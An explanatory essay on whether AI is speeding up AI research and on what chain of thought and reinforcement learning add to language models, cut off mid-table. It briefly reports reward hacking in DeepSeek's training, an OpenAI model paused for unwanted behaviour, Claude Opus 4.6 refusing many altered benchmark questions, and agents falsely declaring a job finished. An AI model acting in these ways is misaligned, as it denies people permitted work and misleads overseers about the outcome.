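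Readers can't check much of the reasoning either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The assessment is therefore good evidence that scores are rising faster, but its explanation of why is a well-informed opinion. It also describes AI mostly as helping human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff spoke of "signs of life".

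### Bottlenecks, money and risk

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, roughly estimates how much more. A model's capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast as before to double overall progress. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra puts the figure at about two to three times. Finding better methods takes labour, L, and compute for experiments, C. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(L × C). With C unchanged, doubling this rate requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Because the easy ideas also run out sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to around ten times the labour.

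Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times on average in informal Slack polls. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but the staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR gave the polls little weight.

Cotra's formula lets extra labour make up for a shortage of compute. A reader of a LessWrong post by Kwa, another METR researcher, considered the opposite assumption, that research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If half of a researcher's time goes on the other work, even instant, free code can at most double the output. By the same logic, once all the chips are in use, faster researchers only make the queue for them longer.

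OpenAI's records suggest that such a queue exists. In August 2026 it placed new security restrictions on its Astra model, and over the following week the processors allotted to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so outsiders can't tell how METR weighed the supply of chips.

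Laboratories may find it harder to add judgement than to add chips. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Running more experiments helps only if someone can tell which results to pursue. At OpenAI, people still make those decisions, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write.

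The companies also have a commercial interest in these claims. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was at work, and investors may well like the idea of a product that improves itself. But this interest doesn't always favor higher numbers, because Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to fast progress. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, the company said the overall effect plausibly exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

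Some of the strongest doubts about the goal come from the people pursuing it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model built for long tasks had shown new kinds of unwanted behaviour in internal use, and that the company had paused access until it had better safeguards. In September, Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked the industry to slow down. OpenAI kept March 2028 as the date for the full researcher in its announcement about the intern, published the same weekend as Pachocki's warning.

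## What written reasoning and reinforcement learning add to a language model

Unlike the text predictors of 2021, reasoning models write out their working and are trained on problems with answers that can be checked automatically. Computer scientists have proved quite strong results about what the written steps make possible. Researchers still disagree about what the training adds, which is harder to establish.

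### What a model can compute in one pass

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a neural network built as a stack of layers. The model passes the text through the stack once to choose each token. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a longer problem increases the work within each layer but not the number of layers. This is a handicap when each step of a problem depends on the one before.

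A person given five numbered cups in a row and a long list of instructions for rearranging them can find the final order by working down the list and keeping track of the current order. A transformer that answers immediately has to combine the whole list within its fixed number of layers, and computer scientists widely conjecture that no such transformer can do this for lists of every length. If the transformer instead writes down the order after every instruction, each new line requires only one rearrangement. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a number of written steps proportional to the length of the list is enough.

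*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results showing that transformers that answer directly can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows, their number of gates grows at most polynomially, and each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote. The results assume that the numbers inside the network have roughly log n bits of precision for an input of length n.

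In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), Feng, Zhang and colleagues applied this limit to evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used whole numbers modulo a prime, so that every number is a single token. Besides limited precision, they assumed that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input size. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but few experts doubt it. Under these assumptions, for any number of layers and any polynomial limit on the network's width, there is a problem size at which no such transformer gets every answer right without writing out its working. If it does write out its working, five layers are enough for arithmetic of any length and four for equations.

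These tasks are difficult mainly because they are hard to do in parallel, not because they need a lot of calculation. Each token the model writes is fed back into its first layer, so the effective depth of the computation grows as the model writes out more of its reasoning.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power different numbers of steps provide.

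| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can then compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a computer can do with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, such as tracking the cups |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

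The upper limits hold for fairly realistic transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal had to idealise the transformer to prove that it can reach the abilities in the last three rows. They assumed that each attention head (a unit that looks up information elsewhere in the text) spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it selects, and that the network normalises its numbers in a slightly unusual way. They also acknowledge that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps would probably be intractable in practice.

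These theorems show what a model could do with some setting of its weights, but they don't show that training will find that setting. Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on arithmetic, equations and two other problems. Models that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while models that learned from worked solutions became reliable and could handle longer problems than those they had trained on. But those models had complete, correct solutions to imitate. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating the theory to trained models is a central challenge for the field.

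According to the theory, a fixed number of layers doesn't by itself mean that a model must fail at long tasks with many dependent steps, provided the model writes down its intermediate results. However, the proofs assume that it writes each result correctly, whereas a real model makes errors that can build up. The proofs also don't show that the text a trained model writes reflects the computation behind its answer.

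### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its training method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The simplest case is R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning straight after pre-training, without first training it on worked solutions.

Each training step uses 32 questions. The model writes 16 attempts at each one, choosing its tokens partly at random so that the attempts differ. Software then scores every attempt by fixed rules. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming, it runs the code against tests. The model also earns a reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer, but the score does not depend on whether the reasoning is sound.

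The next stage compares attempts at the same question, which is why DeepSeek calls the method group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If attempt i has reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and two are correct. Leaving aside the reward for form, the two correct attempts each have a reward of 1 and the other six have a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so rare successes are reinforced more strongly. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

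Finally, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. It limits the credit a single update can get for changing an attempt's probability. A penalty also discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. The updated model then generates later attempts. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

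R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Accuracy on the hardest level of MATH, a broader set of competition problems, rose from about 55% to about 90%.

R1-Zero's reasoning also grew steadily longer, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. After step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The use of "wait" rose sharply at about the same time, after step 8,000. DeepSeek's claim that the growth in length was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications" is therefore too strong.

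R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model already trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many written chains of reasoning. Some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says pre-trained models have substantial potential for reasoning, which reinforcement learning unlocks.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the model it released to the public, DeepSeek added training on example answers and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, hardly more than R1-Zero. Its conversational, first-person style came partly from examples that human annotators had rewritten, and DeepSeek warns readers not to take the style as a sign of human-like intelligence.

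The method depends heavily on a reliable way to check answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. When it used another model to judge how helpful answers were, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward instead of doing what its developers wanted. The same problem makes it hard to train models on tasks that require judgement.

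### Whether training creates ability

R1-Zero may have improved because training taught it to solve problems that the base model couldn't, or because the base model could already solve them occasionally and training made those successes more frequent.

Researchers try to separate these explanations with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Making only k attempts would give a noisy estimate, so they make a larger number, n, and count the correct ones, c. The estimate for one problem is

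pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. With two correct attempts out of eight, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. A benchmark score is the average over all its problems.

When k is large, pass@k can be high even if the model rarely solves the problem. A model that succeeds once in every hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%.

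Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. With one attempt, the trained models were clearly better. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the models without this training caught up and generally overtook them. The researchers also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through its training. On test problems of olympiad level, its scores in per cent were:

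| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The training nearly tripled the model's success on a single attempt while slightly reducing the range of problems it could solve at all. The range also narrowed on the 2024 AIME, where the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and a trained version solved 19 of those 23. In one set of programming problems, however, the trained model solved one that the base model never did.

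A model can guess a numerical answer by luck if it tries hundreds of times, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model solved 25 of the hardest problems in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. On the hardest AIME problems, the figure was five out of six, excluding one unclear case. The base models also caught up in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

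Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. The distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested did better than its base model at every k, which makes it less likely that their measure can't detect new ability.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as researchers then practised it, stayed within the abilities of the base model. Their design is good at showing that the base model could already find a solution in a given number of attempts. It can't establish a fixed limit on what the model can solve, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. They acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts.

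The gain in reliability still matters despite this result. If only one of 256 repairs works, the owner of the booking program has little use for them unless an automatic test can pick out the working one. On a long task, an agent also needs to produce a sensible next step most of the time.

### What later experiments add

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a smaller study, supports Yue and colleagues. It examined 29 word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always choosing its most probable token, solved only after training. With random sampling, the original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training came from presenting answers in the expected format, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning. These problems were fairly easy, so the result is weak evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

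With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that no algorithm in GRPO's family can make progress if the base model cannot produce any correct answer.

But the model changes during training. Practice on moderately hard problems might raise its chance of solving a harder one from one in a million to one in a hundred, which is high enough for ordinary training to improve it further. The base model's success rate therefore does not necessarily limit what long training can achieve. The run in the table lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the outcome. Supporters of longer training, including the ProRL researchers, argue that it can extend what a model is able to solve.

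Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to move the boundary of what a model can solve in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled 256 attempts at each problem to find those the model solved rarely or never. They then trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near that boundary, followed by ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this procedure three times. Across five models, it raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

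A few examples can therefore help extend the range of problems a model can solve. But the stronger model's solutions introduced new ideas, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation extends this range. The experiment is evidence that such solutions and reinforcement learning can extend it together, but doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do alone.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied where in an answer the gain from reinforcement learning arises. They trained a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO and tested both the original and trained models on 120 AIME problems. Training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This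 raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

Part of the gain came from the first word. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The later insertions contributed more to the gain. They also strongly affected the text that followed. The mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own, although the base model wrote about 96% of the tokens.

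These results suggest that training does more than make a model more decisive. If it did only that, pushing the base model further toward its most probable answers would give the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues tried a method that does this, and it gave no consistent improvement on the AIME. Inserting the base model's own most probable tokens at the points of disagreement recovered only a small part of the later gain, so the training had supplied information about which choice to make. But the base model must already have had most of the necessary skills, because it could complete a solution after a few well-placed hints.

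The experiment also complicates the finding that training narrows a model's range. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, against 61.4% for the trained model. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't have to cost so much variety. (The comparison gives both systems the same number of attempts, but the mixture needs more computing power because it runs two models.)

For small models and a few hundred steps of training, the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. It is weaker evidence about the systems that laboratories now use, which have larger base models and may have had far more training. It also doesn't establish that the existing abilities are mere pattern matching. If a base model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, pass@k records that success but not how the model reached the solution.

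### Training on long runs

When DeepSeek published its method, it had not yet applied large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering because testing the results took too long. R1 also couldn't use tools such as search engines. Yue and colleagues suggested that training agents over many turns might overcome the limits they had found, since an agent gets information from its environment that the base model's own text doesn't contain. Such training faces a problem that is much milder for single answers.

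*Self-Credit* (2026) formally describes the usual set-up, in which an agent's entire run gets a single reward of 1 or 0 for its final answer. GRPO then compares several runs on the same question, as it does with several answers to a mathematics problem.

The reward is therefore sparse, since each run yields one number whether it makes two tool calls or a hundred. According to *TRACE* (2026), such rewards work reliably for short reasoning but become highly variable as runs grow to tens or hundreds of calls. If a task is so hard that every run in the group fails, the model learns nothing from the hundreds of calls the developers paid for.

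Even when a group contains both successes and failures, it is hard to tell which decisions produced each result, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose eight agents try to repair the booking program, and two of them pass tests of both the appointment page and the reminder emails. Basic GRPO gives an advantage of +1.73 to every turn in those two runs, including ten turns that one agent spent reading irrelevant payment code. It gives −0.58 to every turn in the other six, even a correct repair of the time-zone conversion by an agent that then forgot the emails. Over enough runs these mistakes tend to average out, because useful actions appear more often in successful runs. But long runs take a lot of computation, and each contains many turns that made no difference.

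An older solution is to train a second network, called a value model or critic, to predict the final reward from any point in the run. A turn then gets credit if it raises the predicted reward. DeepSeek did not use a critic for R1 because the second network is usually about as large as the first, and because a model may later revise what it has written, which makes the outcome hard to predict from a partial answer. *GraphHCA* (2026) similarly argues that, for agents, training a critic takes substantial resources with models of this size and is especially difficult when rewards are sparse.

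Researchers have therefore looked for ways to judge individual turns with less computation, and some methods do this after the run has finished. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the language model looks back over the run and re-estimates the value of each step. *GraphHCA* expresses hindsight credit as the chance of success after an action divided by the chance of success before it. If agents succeed in 20% of runs from the point where they suspect the time-zone conversion, and in 60% once they have also read the email code, then reading that code has a ratio of 3. A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference to the chance of success.

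Judging each turn separately also introduces errors, because the estimate for one situation may rest on very few runs. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes mixing credit for the whole run with credit for the individual step. The mix depends on the probability the model assigned to its response, and the method treats a low probability as a sign that the turn involved a real decision. It had the highest average success rates of the methods compared on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The tests used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much the method would help a much stronger agent on a real program.

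*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) observes that most of these methods mainly redistribute an external reward. If no run succeeds, they have little to distribute. *TRACE* avoids this problem in search tasks by having a separate model with fixed weights estimate the probability of the correct answer after every tool call. The agent's action earns credit according to the change in that probability. A search that finds the crucial document can therefore earn credit even if the agent later misreads it. The changes add up to the difference between the probabilities at the start and end of the run, so an agent gains little by repeating a useful search. In the researchers' tests, agents trained this way learned faster and also improved on searches of the open web.

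This works because the developers know the answer in advance and can write it in a few words. For a deep research report, developers have to decide what makes one report better than another before they can credit any of the searches behind it.

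## Experiments that alter problems to detect pattern matching

To test for pattern matching, researchers compare a model's accuracy on a set of problems with its accuracy on altered versions that can be solved the same way. They might change the names or numbers, add an irrelevant sentence, or replace familiar symbols with unfamiliar ones. If accuracy drops, the model probably relied on similarities between the original problems and its training examples.

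This inference holds only if nothing else changed. Larger numbers, for instance, make the arithmetic harder, and rewording can make a question ambiguous. A steady score isn't conclusive either. Developers may have trained a newer model on previously published altered problems, and a model that only swaps phrases can pass a test that only changes names.

### Multiplication and logic puzzles

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three kinds of problem: multiplying whole numbers, working out from clues who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two that are next to each other. Without special training, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew.

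The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became nearly perfect on new questions of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out steps did not fix this, and neither did continuing to train it long after its accuracy stopped rising, which cost $50,000 in one run.

Making a multiplication larger changes more than its surface. It adds steps, and each step can introduce an error, so the collapse could come from accumulated errors as well as from pattern matching. Dziri and colleagues tested matching more directly by counting how often the partial calculations behind each test question had appeared in the training data. They had appeared much more often for questions that the model answered correctly. The model's written steps were also a poor guide to where its answers came from. On four-digit by two-digit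 products, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after written steps that contained at least one mistake.

The frequency result is only a correlation, since the researchers had no access to the models' internals. They also argued that writing out the steps could not overcome the basic difficulty. But the small transformers that Feng and colleagues trained on worked solutions that same year handled longer problems than those they were trained on, so the failure doesn't apply to every transformer and task.

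### School problems with new numbers and irrelevant facts

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made much smaller changes. The group, mostly at Apple, took 100 questions from GSM8K, the collection of school word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 new problems, which they set to 25 models. In a further version they added a clause that sounds relevant but has no effect on the answer. One of these problems, lightly reworded, is:

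> On Friday Oliver picks 44 kiwis, and on Saturday 58. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, though five of those are slightly smaller than usual. How many kiwis does he have?

The size of the fruit doesn't matter, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and the open model Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

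| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were trying to reproduce steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

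The middle column only weakly supports this. GPT-4o and Llama3 hardly changed, and with only 100 original problems, a fall of a few points can easily be due to chance. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated this part of the study on 20 of the open models, adjusting for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

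The remaining failures had varied causes. The small model phi-2 seemed to struggle mainly with arithmetic, since its drop disappeared when it could write a program for a computer to run. Only Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B had failures for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. They tested no model above 30 billion parameters and did not examine the irrelevant clauses.

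Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a problem should solve every version in which only the names differ, so a model's consistency on each problem matters more than its average. Gemma2-9b was not consistent in this way. Testing for consistency is better than comparing averages, though people don't quite meet that standard either.

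The irrelevant clauses caused drops in performance that were far too large to be due to chance. The drops persisted when the researchers first showed the model eight solved versions of the same question without the clause. However, an extra clause makes a problem longer as well as more distracting, so length could explain some of the drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release these problems, so *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes building a new set, along with a control in which the added clause has the same length and numbers but is less distracting.

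School problems usually include only facts that matter, so a reader could reasonably suspect that the small kiwis matter too. Some pupils would probably subtract them. Mirzadeh and colleagues expected a pupil who understood the mathematics to be steadier than the models, but they did not test any pupils. *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (2024) shows how such a comparison could work. It divided 35 young people aged 13 to 18, all with competition experience, into groups of similar average age and gave the groups different versions of combinatorics problems, 125 versions in total. A drop in a model's score shows that the model is fragile, but a comparison like this is needed to show that it is more fragile than a person.

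A drop in the average score is also weak evidence of how a model reached the answers that stayed correct. o1-preview still solved 77.4% of problems when each contained a misleading clause. It may have reasoned through those and matched patterns in the rest, or matched patterns throughout and sometimes been lucky. Causal studies of a model's internals are better suited to distinguishing these possibilities.

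### Models that have seen only what the researchers chose

Nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly what a commercial model was trained on, so it is hard to tell whether a problem is new to it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this difficulty by training models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on an artificial task.

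The task has two operations on strings of letters. One shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate result. On combinations they had practised, their working and answers were right 100% of the time.

In one test, the researchers then trained the models on every pair except the alphabet shift followed by itself. Two shifts of 13 places bring each letter back to itself, so the correct answer is the original string. The models got the intermediate step right every time but the final answer right only 0.01% of the time. According to Zhao and colleagues, the models followed the most similar pair they had practised, which for APPLE would mean shifting the letters to get NCCYR and then moving the N to the end, giving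 CCYRN.

Another test produced the opposite mismatch. Models that had practised the two operations in only one order were tested on the other order, which gives the same result. Every time, they gave the right answer but showed the wrong working. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

This is unusually clean evidence of pattern matching, because the researchers knew everything the models had seen. It shows that a tidy chain of thought can come from a learned routine that doesn't extend to a closely related case. But these models had little reason to learn that operations can combine freely, since their training data contained only two operations and a few pairs. A model trained on millions of programs has seen far more combinations. Adding about 0.015% of data from the missing case was also enough for the models to learn it quickly.

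Zhao and colleagues found similar trends after training two existing models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of data. They acknowledge that nobody can measure how much a question differs from the training data of a large commercial model. Their explanation of why chain of thought fails is therefore hard to test on the models that matter most for long tasks.

### What happened with newer models

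Some of these weaknesses have shrunk a great deal in the strongest models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 changes to problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. For example, they reversed the letters of every word, mixed the words of two problems together, or wrote the text in a zigzag. The mathematics stayed the same, and each question included the rule for undoing the change.

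GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely resilient to the alterations. Claude Opus 4.6 lost many points because it refused to answer many of the altered questions, which is a fault but isn't evidence of pattern matching. The open reasoning models' average accuracy fell by up to 54%, and by 100% on some alterations. Part of this drop may come from the difficulty of decoding the altered text, since Golikov and colleagues also counted answers that hit the length limit as wrong.

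Models still do worse when symbols are unfamiliar. *A2RBench* (2026) tested models on 1,054 abstract puzzles and replaced the symbols in some of them with others. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had similar overall scores, 40.9% and 39.0%, but replacing the symbols lowered Gemini's score by 4.6 percentage points and GPT-5's by 17.7. Models with nearly the same overall score can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on familiar symbols.

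Models also remain sensitive to wording, especially on harder problems. *FormInv* (2026) gave nine models different wordings of the same mathematical statements. On 100 hard theorems, every model scored at least 17% on the paper's measure of inconsistency. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, were the most consistent, although reasoning made no systematic difference on easier theorems. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) found that asking for a chain of thought reduced but did not eliminate the drop in performance on altered versions of school problems in Bangla. Neither study used the newest models, and none of the four repeats the kiwi test on a current frontier model.

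### Humanity's First Exam

The most recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four. Within each family, the names, layout or details change, but the skill and difficulty are meant to stay the same.

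Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. The main score estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times out of four. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4). Six correct answers give 1, and five give 5/15, or a third. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions, so one wrong answer out of 24 reduces it from 100% to 33%.

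The table gives the results in per cent. The last two columns also require 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | One try | All 16 correct | Mathematics and algorithms | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |

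These five models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would answer 16 in a row correctly only about 61% of the time. The actual scores are higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors.

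Another model classified 73% of the wrong answers as misreadings of an image, such as miscounting objects or mistaking a direction. More reasoning helped little with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score for mathematics and algorithms fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

The clearest sign of pattern matching is a model giving the standard answer to a well-known riddle whose key detail has changed. These errors and cases where the model accepted a false premise together made up 8% of wrong answers, or less than 1% of all answers. They were this rare even though Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. This kind of pattern matching still occurs, but it explains few of the failures here.

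All the questions were written for the exam, so it doesn't measure a drop from familiar to unfamiliar problems. Models did about equally well on the first question in a family and on its variants. The gap in the table therefore measures inconsistency, which can have causes other than pattern matching.

Such a strict score is especially vulnerable to faulty questions. In an audit, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 families for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task. They can't rule out that some faults remain. GPT-6.2 Astra's shortfall of 7.6 points equals about ten families, so a few bad questions could account for a noticeable part of it. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) likewise revised existing tests before checking which ones a model could pass with a perfect score.

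People also made mistakes. Working without a calculator, they answered the first question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time. The researchers did not test people on the variants or on repeated attempts. One question in the larger candidate pool asked about an event that never happened, and three of the four people who answered it named a real treaty. Critics would readily call that mistake pattern matching if a model made it. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and most accurate on images.

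### From single answers to long tasks

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the whiplash of reading both that reasoning models collapse on puzzles and that one of them solved a famous open problem in mathematics. The two are compatible. Solving an open problem shows the best that a model can do, while altered and repeated questions show how often it fails at something simple. (The puzzles in question, such as the Tower of Hanoi, mostly test length.)

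A long task depends on both. The agent repairing the booking program must read files that have nothing to do with the fault and ignore them, as a model must ignore the small kiwis, but on a larger scale. It might also check its work by looking at a picture of the appointment page. If it misreads the date, it could declare the job finished while the fault remains. Tests of single answers are good at finding these weaknesses, and the clustering of errors suggests that trying again will not always help.

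Golikov and colleagues tested something slightly closer to a long task. They asked models to solve several unrelated problems in one reply and marked only the last. The problems were unaltered, but the open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, still became less accurate on the last one. The commercial models lost less accuracy. Earlier working can therefore make a model less accurate on a later problem that doesn't depend on it.

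In a real task, the later steps do depend on the earlier ones, and the agent can act on what it finds. The exam's questions allow one reply and no tools, so a wrong count stays wrong, but an agent that writes a faulty line of code may see a test fail and correct it. These experiments don't measure whether an agent will notice its errors, choose sensible subgoals, or keep track of what it has already changed. A model with a few unreliable steps could still finish a long job if it checks them well. Passing every altered problem also doesn't guarantee that a model will remember the reminder emails.

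## How errors add up over many steps

An agent repairing the booking program may have to get a hundred actions right, so a small chance of error at each one matters far more than it would in a single answer. The simplest estimate assumes that the task has n steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability p regardless of the others, and that one error ruins the task. The probability of finishing is then pⁿ.

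To find the longest chain that the agent can complete with probability s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
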